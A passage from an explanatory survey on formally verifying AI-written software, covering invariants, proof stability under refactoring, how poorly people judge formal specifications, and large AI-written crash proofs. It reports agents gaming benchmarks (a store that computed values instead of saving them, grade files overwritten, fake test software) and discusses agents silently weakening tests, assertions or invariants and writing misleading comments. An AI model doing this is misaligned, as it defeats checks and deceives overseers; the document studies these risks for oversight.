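Much of the behaviour that a patch must preserve may not be written down anywhere. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, the database that a coding agent made six times faster. It was a key-value store, which saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's program calculated them when asked instead of storing them. The program passed every correctness test. The specification omitted the requirement that a store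 must keep what its users put in it. Few people would think to state that requirement, and the researchers write that they didn't either.

Including the rule "a read returns the value last written under that name" in the specification would not have been enough to catch the fault. The faulty program always satisfies this rule on the benchmark's predictable values, so a test or an assertion using those values would have passed. A test with random values would have exposed the fault, and an attempt to prove the rule for all values would have failed.

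Zeng and colleagues found the same weakness when they attacked an early version of their own benchmark. Caching answers for repeated inputs made an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the legitimate reference solution. They now vary the inputs on every timed call.

Krentsel and colleagues take the database case from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), which describes a tool that generates such databases to order. The tool includes an adversarial auditor. Its databases had to pass both the original tests and those discovered through auditing, and they did so for all 18 specifications in the study. Claude Code without the tool either exploited the benchmark or produced slower databases.

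### What happens to a proof when the code changes

If the verifier runs after every change, it will reject code that breaks a proved invariant, but it may also reject code that preserves the invariant. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They started with small Lean programs from VERINA, the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, and rewrote them in ways that should not affect the results. They kept 458 rewritten versions that Lean could prove equivalent to the originals. Then they checked the old proof, unchanged, against each new version.

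Giving the result a temporary name before returning it broke no proofs. After the body of the function was moved into a helper function, only 2.2 percent of the proofs supplied with VERINA still worked, and between 10 and 25 percent of those written by three models specialised in proving. Nearly all the supplied proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition, which after the move is only a call to the helper.

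The repairs were often small. Mandiga and Li tried a fixed one-word edit on broken proofs that it might repair, and it worked for 51 of 54 supplied proofs and 58 of 85 model-written ones. Most of the programs with supplied proofs are about a line long, so proofs about real systems may take more work to repair.

False alarms of this kind matter for oversight. If a harmless code cleanup breaks the proof, an agent whose only goal is to get the build to pass can either repair the proof or weaken the property it has to prove. Repairing the proof has to be easy, or the agent may weaken the property instead.

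Two benchmarks suggest that rewriting proofs is becoming easier. In one, *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) took 849 functions from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system and a storage system. They deleted each function's proof and had models write a new one without changing the code or the contract. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 94 percent, and o4-mini, an older and smaller model, on 17 percent.

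In 460 of the tasks, human experts had broken the proof into intermediate results called lemmas. Opus 4.5 completed 92 percent of these proofs when it could see the statements of the lemmas and 87 percent when it had to find its own. On the hardest project, the controller for a system that manages servers, it completed only 41 percent without the experts' lemmas, at an average cost of $96 per task.

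*VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) did the same for programs that run several processes at once. In some tasks, the agent gets a system's invariants and one of its possible steps, and must prove that the step preserves the invariants. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Luna filled 75 to 85 percent of the gaps when given one at a time, but completed only 29 to 47 percent of the modules when all the selected proofs in a module were missing.

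Simple arithmetic may explain most of the drop in success from single gaps to whole modules. Modules had between two and eight gaps, and an agent with an independent 80 percent chance of filling each gap would complete about 43 percent of the modules. The agents also had the same 20 minutes for a whole module as for one gap. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest another explanation, that coordinating several repairs is harder than making them one at a time.

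Neither benchmark tests maintenance directly. In both, the code was correct, the contract matched it, and a proof was known to exist. After a real change, the code may be wrong, the invariant may be outdated, or the proof may only need a small edit, and the agent has to find out which.

There is little direct evidence on whether invariants survive later changes to the code. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) provides the closest evidence. When its agent fixes a compiler bug and the fix changes verified code, the agent also updates the correctness proofs. Its authors know of no earlier work in which automatic code repairs trigger such updates. *Event-B Agent* (2026), a system that writes and repairs formal models, replays every proof after each change to the model. Any such tool needs this simple precaution so that a proof of the old version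 can't count for the new one.

The compression program lean-zip shows that an invariant can survive repeated changes by agents. According to Lorica, the agents' work helped it compress a 212-megabyte collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust, although other libraries were faster still. The rule that decompression returns the original data held throughout. But this is an easier case than the fee, because making a program faster never requires a change to that rule.

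### Prose, tests, assertions and proofs

Whether anyone notices that the fee conflicts with the invariant depends on where the team keeps the invariant. The table covers the case where an agent adds the fee to the transfer function and changes nothing else.

| Where the rule is | What happens when the agent adds the fee | How an agent could silently weaken the rule |
|---|---|---|
| a comment or an instruction file | nothing; a comment that the total stays 150 is now false | reword it, or leave it false |
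| a test | it fails, if it makes a transfer and checks the total | change the expected total to 149 |
| a run-time assertion | the program stops at the first transfer | delete it, or change "equals" to "at most" |
| a proof about the code | the verifier rejects the change | weaken the condition to be proved |
| a proof about a separate model | nothing; the proof still passes | leave the model as it was |

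A rule written in prose works only if the agent reads it and decides to follow it. SlopCodeBench provides indirect evidence that an agent may follow an instruction at first but not keep to it. Orlanski and colleagues prompted agents to write cleaner code, and the code started out cleaner but deteriorated with each extension as quickly as it did without the prompts. Those prompts concerned style, and a precise rule such as "the total stays 150" may hold up better.

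Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, argues for moving the important rules into the build, the automatic process that compiles and checks a program. An agent that works on the code months later may never read the conversation in which someone explained a rule, but the build will fail if the agent breaks it. Eisele tried this with a Java class that tracks stock, which must never become negative. A coding agent wrote ordinary tests, a TLA+ model and a Lean proof for it.

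Only the tests run the Java code. The model and the Lean proof concern definitions separate from that code, so the proof would still pass if an agent later broke the Java method. This makes such a proof more misleading than a stale comment, because people expect comments to go out of date.

Some rules, such as "these tests are enough to show that transfers work", can't be turned into a test or a proof. For these, nikomatsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, suggests that the agent write down its reasons in ordinary language and list the files it relied on. An automatic check can't judge the reasons, but it can detect when a listed file changes and block further work until the agent has reviewed them. In the accounts program, the recorded reason might be that a transfer subtracts and adds the same amount. Adding the fee changes the transfer function, so the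 agent would have to reconsider. It might still reach the wrong conclusion, but other agents can recheck the recorded reasons later.

Another approach is to update the description along with the code. *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that manages a codebase through a natural-language specification. The system checks the specification by rebuilding the source code from it alone, and updates it with every change. This should keep the specification accurate, which helps readers. But a specification that always follows the code can't stop a bad change. If the agent's change made every transfer lose 5, the updated specification could accurately record the loss. To act as a constraint, the specification needs some part that stays fixed when the code changes.

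### Who may change the rule

An agent that can edit both the code and the rule can always make them agree. The simplest protection is to forbid changes to the rule, as AxDafny and VerusWeave do. In VerusWeave, a separate program compares the submission with the original in a fresh environment, so the check doesn't rely on the agent's report.

The checking software needs protection too. When Zeng and colleagues attacked their own benchmark, one submission started a background process that overwrote the file holding the grade. Another planted a fake version of the test software that reported every test as passed. Both attacks worked until the researchers moved the grading out of the agent's reach. Lorica (2026) argues more generally in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that telling an agent not to touch a sensitive system is weaker than removing its access. In October 2026,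 OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Freezing every invariant would be too rigid, though. It would block the bank's fee, and in gpsd it would have kept a limit of 184 satellites after a working receiver had reported 230. Letting the agent propose changes to invariants but not approve them would be better.

A solver can reduce the number of proposals people have to read. If it can prove that the new invariant implies the old one, everything users relied on still holds, and the change can go through automatically. The same test works for postconditions. For a precondition, the old one must imply the new one, because a stricter precondition rules out calls that used to be allowed, as the new limit of 99 does.

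Under this scheme, a person would review both "at most 150" and the version with a fee account, since neither implies that A and B still add up to 150. This is appropriate because the solver can't check whether the bank agreed to a fee.

We don't yet know how often agents would silently weaken an invariant if they were free to. The benchmarks either fixed the specification in advance or gave the agent a new one, so the agent never had to decide whether a rule should change. An experiment could give agents a series of requests, some of which conflict with a stated invariant, and count how often they report the conflict, revise the invariant honestly or loosen it without comment. It would also need to record whether the person approving the change noticed that "at most 150" permits any loss.

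## Whether people can judge the invariants they are shown

If an agent asks to change "the total stays 150" to "the total is at most 150", someone has to notice that the new rule lets the total fall. Stated invariants make oversight easier only if people can judge them faster or more reliably than they can read the code. In most experiments so far, people have judged formal conditions poorly.

### Assertions about short Python functions

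Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, had 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judge postconditions written by language models. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an English description and a postcondition, and decided whether the postcondition was correct. They could assume that the code was right, and a postcondition counted as correct if it never rejected a correct output.

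The participants correctly judged 73.9 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones, no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether or not they were right.

One function returns a sorted list of the distinct elements that two lists share. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the faulty postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of the people who saw this postcondition rejected it, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it. People leaned towards rejection for a function that matches parentheses, where 82 percent rejected the faulty postcondition but only 18 percent accepted the correct one.

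Suppose that 90 of every 100 postconditions an agent writes are correct. Reviewers with the study's average accuracy would accept about 67 of the correct ones and 5 of the 10 faulty ones. The faulty share would fall only from 10 percent of the postconditions written to about 7 percent of those accepted, and the reviewers would reject more than 20 correct ones.

Participants who spotted a faulty postcondition also spent longer on it, averaging 123 seconds, compared with 97 for those who wrongly accepted one. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice with assertions improved accuracy. The form of the condition may matter more. In an exploratory analysis, participants did better on arithmetic equalities, such as "the total equals 150", and worse on conditions of the form "if this, then that".

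GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these postconditions, and newer models would make fewer mistakes. The mistakes that remain might be harder to spot, however.

The study provides less evidence about postconditions that are too weak, which it counted as correct. An overseer most needs people to catch these, because a verifier won't flag them.

Participants rated how completely each postcondition described its function. Kaufman and colleagues compared the ratings of the correct postconditions with a measure of how many bugs each one could detect, and concluded that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. But the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement, so a single rating is weak evidence of how strong a particular postcondition is.

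### Specifications that allow too much

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, had earlier tested more directly whether people notice a weak specification. They asked 62 adults to check rules for a robot that plays capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which can state that something must hold throughout a given period or happen at some point during it.

To win, the robot had to avoid its opponents, reach a flag and bring it home. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. For example, a specification that required the robot to reach the flag but not to bring it home would be invalid, because the robot could satisfy it by stopping at the flag. Each participant saw 30 cases and chose between three answers: valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the specification, and invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose.

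Participants gave the right answer 45 percent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one would have scored about 50 percent. People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

Most participants came from the general public, but the 13 who knew formal methods did only somewhat better. They were also very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods rarely practise this kind of checking, so experience in auditing or quality assurance might be more useful.

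These results conflict with the common claim that people can understand formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent to people, but none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

People also misread individual formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Two members of the team had noticed a mistake in a talk's introduction to LTL that the speaker and the rest of the audience missed. The team then gave written surveys to 90 students, another 57 students, and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and interviewed 11 more students.

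The participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. In the later rounds, they also judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. They made errors in all three tasks. "Until" was one source of confusion. In LTL, "the account is frozen until the owner confirms" implies that the owner will eventually confirm, but in everyday English it does not.

Writing formulas caused the most errors. That is a reason to have a model write the formula and a person read it, but people also make mistakes when reading formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data on sequences of states and found that, in one round, people shown a sequence that broke the formula were not right significantly more often than they were wrong.

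### How a paraphrase can hide a flaw

Having the model explain each condition in plain language may not help people judge it more accurately. Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Kaufman and colleagues tested explanations more closely by adding comments to some of the postconditions. Some comments matched the postcondition exactly, while others left out part of it, added a requirement, or both. Exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment, but they raised the average time per answer from 94 to 115 seconds.

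Participants who saw comments that left something out were right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for those who saw no comment, but their average confidence was higher, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. The difference in confidence was statistically significant. The difference in accuracy was not, although these participants were significantly less accurate than those who saw exact comments.

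A comment can hide a mistake by omitting the clause that contains it, or hide a weak formula by exaggerating what it guarantees. If the formula is "the total is at most 150" and the comment is "no money is ever created or lost", a reader who checks only the comment will approve a formula that still allows money to be lost. Kaufman and colleagues included exaggerated comments and report no significant harm from them. But their participants were judging whether a postcondition rejected correct answers, so the experiment did not test whether an exaggerated comment hides a weak postcondition.

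Familiar words can mislead readers even when the paraphrase is accurate. Siu and colleagues summarise older experiments by Rick Vinter and others on computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When a specification referred to real-world things, these experts tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the formula. Someone reading a rule about balances and transfers may likewise assume it requires whatever a sensible bank would do.

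For these reasons, high ratings from readers are weak evidence that a specification is good. Ma and colleagues had 17 graduate students, all trained in the specification language, rate contracts for 14 C functions. The students rated SpecSyn's contracts about as highly as the human-written reference contracts, but the study did not test whether the students could spot a faulty contract.

In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that Claude and Llama models had written in a structured form of English, based on food-safety regulations. Across 120 assessments, they rated the specifications highly for completeness and clarity, but in their comments they also reported omitted clauses and invented details.

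### Examples and edge cases

Concrete examples may help more than paraphrases. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more developers to think aloud while they judged five postconditions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where a developer judged a postcondition to be wrong, the developer had worked through an input that would break it, usually to confirm a suspicion. When developers relied on intuition, even in part, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

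But making people produce examples does not seem to be enough. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, ran a follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment with 55 adults and a simpler game. Participants in two of the three groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, the software also checked whether each route obeyed the specification.

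| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| no routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| routes required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| routes required and checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although the time roughly doubled. With only two possible answers, guessing would have scored 50 percent. The figures leave out eight people who gave up.

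The exercise may have drawn attention to the wrong examples, since three winning routes show only that the rules permit success, not whether they also permit failure. One participant had a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would let it. Chlipala's test works the same way, with a hostile competitor who may write any program that meets the specification.

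Hurley and colleagues suggest that software should find such edge cases and show them to people. The tool STL Debugger does something similar by displaying behaviours that a formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that its authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found the tool helpful for correcting their own formulas for dangerous driving situations. They did not measure how much it helped.

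The best measured result for examples comes from TiCoder, a system that asks programmers about test cases. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A programmer describes a function in English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and tests.
2. TiCoder runs the candidates on the tests and ranks the tests. It favours those on which the candidates disagree.
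3. It shows the programmer the top test, which consists of an input and a proposed output.
4. The programmer answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". "Undefined" means that the input breaks the function's precondition. In one version, a programmer who answers "fail" can also supply the right output.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, ranks the remaining code and tests again, and may ask another question.

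For example, if a programmer asks for the elements that two lists share, TiCoder can show a result that contains the same element twice. The request left open whether duplicates are allowed, and the programmer can rule them out by rejecting this result, without reading any code or formula.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) summarises a controlled study of TiCoder with 15 professional developers. The developers judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it, and found the work less mentally demanding.

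Programmers may not need to answer many questions. In benchmark experiments in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), TiCoder's first proposed test matched the intended behaviour for 61 percent of the problems in one set and 73 percent in another. Within ten questions, it had proposed a matching test for 87 percent of the problems in the first set and 96 percent in the second.

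This is the most encouraging human study so far, but it was small and used short benchmark problems. It also concerned tests rather than invariants, and each approved test specifies what should happen for only one input.

The same kind of question could help someone review a changed invariant. If an agent proposes "the total is at most 150", a solver can find a state that the new rule permits and the old one did not, such as balances of 70 and 75 after a transfer of 30. The reviewer would see that 5 has disappeared, and could answer without interpreting the formula. None of these studies tested this.

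### PDD Kit

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype that replaces most code review with questions about intent. GitHub's research group built it with Microsoft Research and published it in November 2026. "PDD" stands for proof-driven development, and the process has seven steps:

1. The team states what it wants in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens."
2. An agent reads the existing code and asks the questions that a careful reviewer would ask. It presents them as decision cards and records the answers in a document called the intent artifact. The plan also marks which parts of the system the proof will take on trust.
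3. Two reviewers must approve the plan.
4. The parts of the intent that can be formalised become contracts in Verus, the verifier for Rust.
5. Verus checks a proof that the agent's code meets the contracts for every input. If the specification contradicts itself, the contradiction goes back to the team as a new decision.
6. Tests cover what the proof can't reach, such as an outside cryptography library. A language model also looks for gaps, which go back to the coding agent.
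7. The team receives the code with "receipts", which state whether each result rests on a proof or on tests, and decides whether to merge it.

The decision cards address a weakness of short rules. A program that never issues admin tokens satisfies "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", and so does one that issues them to suspended administrators. The agent could use a card to ask about either case. This is closer to TiCoder's method than to asking people to approve a formula, so the evidence for it is better. But the agent chooses the questions, so a case it overlooks may never reach the team.

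GitHub Next itself warns that a model that writes its own specification tends to choose statements that "verify but rule out almost nothing", which it calls "vibe verification". It adds that a successful proof of the wrong specification is worse than no proof, because it gives people false confidence.

PDD Kit addresses this by having people settle the intent first, which helps if the Verus contracts then match that intent. GitHub Next says users need no background in formal methods, so many of them will be unable to check the contracts. They could therefore miss a contract that is weaker than the sentence they approved, just as they could miss an exaggerated comment on a formula. The language model that looks for gaps might flag the mismatch, but Agarwal and colleagues found that a model reviewer can miss many faulty specifications.

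Requiring two reviewers helps less when most people miss the same flaw. If each reviewer had an independent 51 percent chance of accepting a faulty assertion, as in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, both would accept it about 26 percent of the time. But 90 percent of participants accepted the faulty postcondition for shared list elements, so two people like them would both accept it about 81 percent of the time. People who review decisions in plain language may do better than people who review assertions, but nobody has published a comparable test of PDD Kit.

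The only trial of PDD Kit described so far was small. According to Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Microsoft post, the team verified the login code of a demonstration shop. They found existing bugs, and the developer reviewed only the intent, not each line of the generated code.

GitHub Next also shows a diagram in which planning takes longer than today and the final review is much shorter. According to the caption, the widths are "illustrative, not measured".

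### The missing comparison with code review

No study here compares people who review invariants with people who review code for the same amount of time. Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues saw both the code and the postcondition, and had no reason to look for bugs in the code. The STL experiments had no code to review. The TiCoder study compared unaided code review to code review with the help of tests.

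People are also poor at finding bugs in code, so 49 percent accuracy on faulty postconditions does not show that code review would be better. Invariants should have the largest advantage over code review when a short condition applies to a large program. "The total stays 150" takes seconds to read, however long the payment system is. For the six-line function that finds shared elements, the postcondition is almost as hard to understand as the code.

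Real specifications can also be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.5 million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people must trust. That is far less to read than the proofs, but still far more than people were asked to judge in any of these experiments.

Some experienced engineers already work without reading the code. *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes a program for managing locks in distributed systems that took about three hours of Brooker's time and a day of work by a coding agent. He has not read a line of the implementation, yet he expects it to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else he has written in 30 years. This is one engineer's expectation about one project, and he would not apply the same standard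 to most business software.

A fair experiment would give two groups of programmers the same requests, the same finished programs and the same amount of time. One group would read the code, and the other would read the invariants, knowing that a verifier had accepted the proof. Some of the programs would contain faults that the invariants were too weak to exclude. Researchers could count how many faults each group found and how many good programs it rejected. A third group could see the invariants and edge cases chosen by a solver.

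The experiment should also include invariants written to mislead the reviewer, which none of these studies did. The incomplete comments that Kaufman and colleagues tested were not meant to raise readers' confidence, but they did, and an untrusted agent could write such comments deliberately.

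## AI-written proofs about software in use

Some properties need little judgement from a reviewer. For example, a library clearly should not crash when it opens a damaged file. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, made this property the goal of a large set of proofs about libraries that other programs depend on. Such proofs used to take experts years, which, as Anthropic notes, made them impractical for most real projects.

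### From fuzz tests to theorems

The project covered 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source code. A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one part of a library, such as the function that reads a compressed file. The fuzzer supplies the bytes and watches for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned these tests into theorems:

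1. The team treated each test, together with the library code it uses, as one compiled program for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. It expressed the expected outcome of the test as a formal statement about that program. For any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement for the proof assistant Rocq.
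4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof against the statement.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the conversion in step 2 was automatic, so nobody had to write a specification for each library. A proof covers every possible input under 64 MB, a number with more than 150 million digits, while a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Anthropic said the whole project took a few weeks.

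The proof is about machine code, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. The compiler does not have to be trusted, because any mistake it makes ends up in the code that the proof covers. Claude did the job that Necula found hardest and left to the code's author.

### The invariants inside the proofs

"The program has not crashed" is true at every step of a good run, but it isn't inductive. Suppose a program reads a file byte by byte and stops when its position equals the end of the file. If the position were past the end, the program might not have crashed yet, but it would keep reading and soon touch memory outside the file. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition, such as "the position is never past the end".

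Compiled code makes such conditions longer because it has no variable called "position", only registers and memory addresses. The invariant has to specify which register holds the position and which addresses hold the file, and that nothing has overwritten the function's return address. The invariant also needs conditions on the library's own data. For example, proving that gpsd never reads past the end of its list of satellites would require the condition that the stored count is no larger than the size of the list.

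A fuzz test contains none of these conditions, so Claude had to supply them as part of its proofs. The loop benchmarks measure the same skill, but on far smaller programs. OpenNET reports 18,000 instructions for a binary, whereas even the harder programs in *INVBENCH* averaged 62 lines of C.

### 180 million lines of proof

OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, which is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The proof of the seL4 kernel needed about 23 lines for each line of C, so the ratio isn't extraordinary. The total is large mainly because there were hundreds of programs, and because one line of C usually becomes several instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a total of a billion lines, which may include work that OpenNET's figure leaves out.

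The comparison with seL4 is only about length. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

An overseer doesn't have to read the 180 million lines, but does have to trust the formal statement, the model of the processor and operating system, and Rocq's kernel. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing previously unpublished trusted components, along with the proofs for programs that needed no code changes, and has invited others to check the work. It is also publishing the statements that Claude could not prove. The 239 entry points are therefore only the successes, so their number doesn't show how often Claude succeeded.

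### Bugs that the proofs exposed

A program that can crash has to be fixed before anyone can prove that it never crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. They included logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Theorem also found a bug in zlib, perhaps the most widely used compression library, although the maintainers don't say whether the finding came from the same project. The bug is described in the changelog in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*. When zlib decompresses data, it keeps a window of recent output, and the calling program provides a 32-kilobyte buffer for it. A file could declare an invalid window size. If the calling program then reset the decompressor and requested the window's contents, zlib could write up to 8 megabytes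 past the end of the buffer. The bug affects versions 1.2.8, from 2013, through 1.3.2.

The supporting invariant here is that the stored window size never exceeds 32 kilobytes. It looks obvious and holds in ordinary use. It fails only when an invalid header is followed by one of two particular calls, so a fuzzer could not find the bug unless its test included that sequence.

Such bugs can also be found without a proof attempt. The same changelog credits an individual developer with finding one and Claude Opus 5.5 with finding another, in which zlib could write uninitialised memory into a compressed file. But a proof attempt also gives a reason to believe that no more bugs of that kind remain in the code it covers.

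That reason applies only to the version the proof covers. Where Claude had to patch a library before proving the theorem, the theorem is about the patched code and doesn't apply to computers that still run the old version.

### A general goal and invented steps

The project showed, on a far larger scale than any earlier experiment, that Claude can find the intermediate conditions that lead to a given goal. It provides much less evidence about a separate ability, deciding what the goal should be, because the goal was the same for every library and came from tests that people had already written.

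For the accounts program, the goal would be that no input makes it crash. A transfer that sends money to the wrong account meets that goal, and so does one that loses 5 each time. Claude might well discover "the list of accounts is never longer than its buffer", because the proof needs it. Claude would have no reason to discover "the total stays 150", because the program can lose money without crashing.

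This also explains why vacuous specifications were not a serious problem in this project. A weak supporting invariant would only have left the proof unfinished, whereas in the contract experiments a model could make its work easier by writing a contract that guaranteed less.

The goal's ban on failed assertions could make a proof more meaningful. If developers have written "assert total = 150" in the code, and the compiled test includes that line, a proof would establish that the assertion holds for every input under 64 MB. A team could choose a few important conditions, write them as ordinary assertions and have a model prove that they never fail. The conditions could even come from a tool like CODE-AUGUR, which has so far used only a fuzzer to test them.

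### zlib's standard and Python's behaviour

Two smaller results in the project concern what a program computes, not just whether it crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. A program that always returned an empty file might never crash, but it would not conform to the standard.

This is a much stronger property, but Claude didn't have to choose it, because the standard has existed since 1996 and engineers have tested it against real files ever since. A bank that wants a new payment system has no equivalent document to start from. The 1996 standard is written in English, so it had to be translated into formal logic, and a mistake in the translation could make the theorem weaker than it sounds.

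The other result is an interpreter for part of the Python language, written in Rust, with a Verus proof that it matches the behaviour of CPython, the standard version of Python. CPython is a large C program, so the proof needs a formal description of CPython's behaviour, and Verus can't check whether that description is accurate.

The team therefore also ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95 percent of the programs and differed for about 850. OpenNET says the differences were known edge cases. As with AWS's language Cedar, tests provide the evidence that the proof is about the right thing, but a random generator may rarely produce the unusual programs on which two interpreters disagree.

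Theorem has tried to produce specifications for such tasks automatically. Its *lf-lean* describes rocq-dove, a tool for translating code from Rocq to Lean. The tool takes any piece of Rocq code, generates a theorem that every valid translation must satisfy, and grades a model's translation and proof against it. Because the tool writes the theorem, the model can't choose an easy specification, and the same tool can supply theorems for any number of programs.

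Theorem argues that this approach applies to more than translation, because many new features in a large codebase are rearrangements of old ones, and their specifications follow from existing specifications. The existing specification covers a faster version of the transfer function, but not the fee of 1, which changes what the function should do.

### One thread on one processor

The crash proofs hold within a simplified model of a computer. The model covers only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, so the proofs don't address cases where one thread frees a piece of memory while another is reading it. Many of these libraries run inside web servers and browsers, which use many threads.

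The model also assumes that the program contains all the code it needs. Most installed software loads shared libraries when it starts, and a different version of a library could behave differently. The model also leaves out faulty hardware. Its memory budget is fixed, so the result may not hold on a machine where memory runs out sooner. Inputs are limited to 64 MB, so the result does not cover bugs that appear only with very large files, such as a 32-bit counter that overflows after two billion bytes.

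The choice of processor probably matters most in practice, because few servers or laptops use RISC-V. A bug in the C code will usually affect every processor, so fixing it helps everyone. But a compiler produces different instructions for each processor, so a theorem about one set of instructions doesn't apply to another. Models of processors can also be wrong. People who verified the small Unix-like kernel xv6 found a mistake in a formal description of RISC-V.

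*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about the full run of a Linux program compiled for x86, the processor design in most laptops and servers. The companies Zellic and V12 believe it is the first published proof of its kind. They combine AI models with expert guidance and want a workflow they can reuse across many programs, although x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

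The proof covers one program, far less than 123 libraries. But Leip's reasons for working at this level apply to both projects. Compiler bugs don't affect the proof, and the method works for code in any language, including machine code written by hand.

### The theorem and the bugs of lean-zip

Another way to get verified software is to rewrite a program in a language designed for proofs. The compression program lean-zip, whose proof survived repeated rewrites for speed, began this way. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib from C to Lean, passed the test suite and proved a theorem about the result. Slightly simplified, the theorem is:

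```
for all data smaller than 1 GiB, and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

This is a good specification because it is short and rules out any loss of data. It permits a compressor that returns the data unchanged, but the test suite would presumably catch that. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it does not specify what should happen when an attacker sends a file that no compressor would make.

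kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tells what happened when its author ran a fuzzer on the program. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, but in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the conclusions of the exercise. There were two bugs, and the proofs covered neither. One let an attacker stop the program from working, and nobody had written a specification that excluded it. The other was the overflow in the runtime, which is written in C++ and which the proof assumed to be correct. Someone has since proposed a fix.

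Neither the fuzzer nor Claude found an invalid memory read in the C code that Lean generated, and both had great difficulty finding any errors. The proof seems to have worked where it applied. The two bugs correspond to two of its known gaps, a missing requirement and a fault in the trusted base. A proof about the compiled binary, like those by Anthropic and Theorem, would have covered the runtime and might have exposed the overflow.

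Lean also keeps the condition attached to the code. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes how a growing team can lose track of an invariant that exists only as a comment. Different people then build components on different assumptions, and the components may be too large to change easily by the time anyone notices.

### An agent toolkit, a blockchain and a prover for hire

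In these projects, the goal was set before the model began. Boris Cherny gave Claude more freedom when he had it formalise the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that this led to 16 changes that fixed bugs, and that it took only a couple of short prompts.

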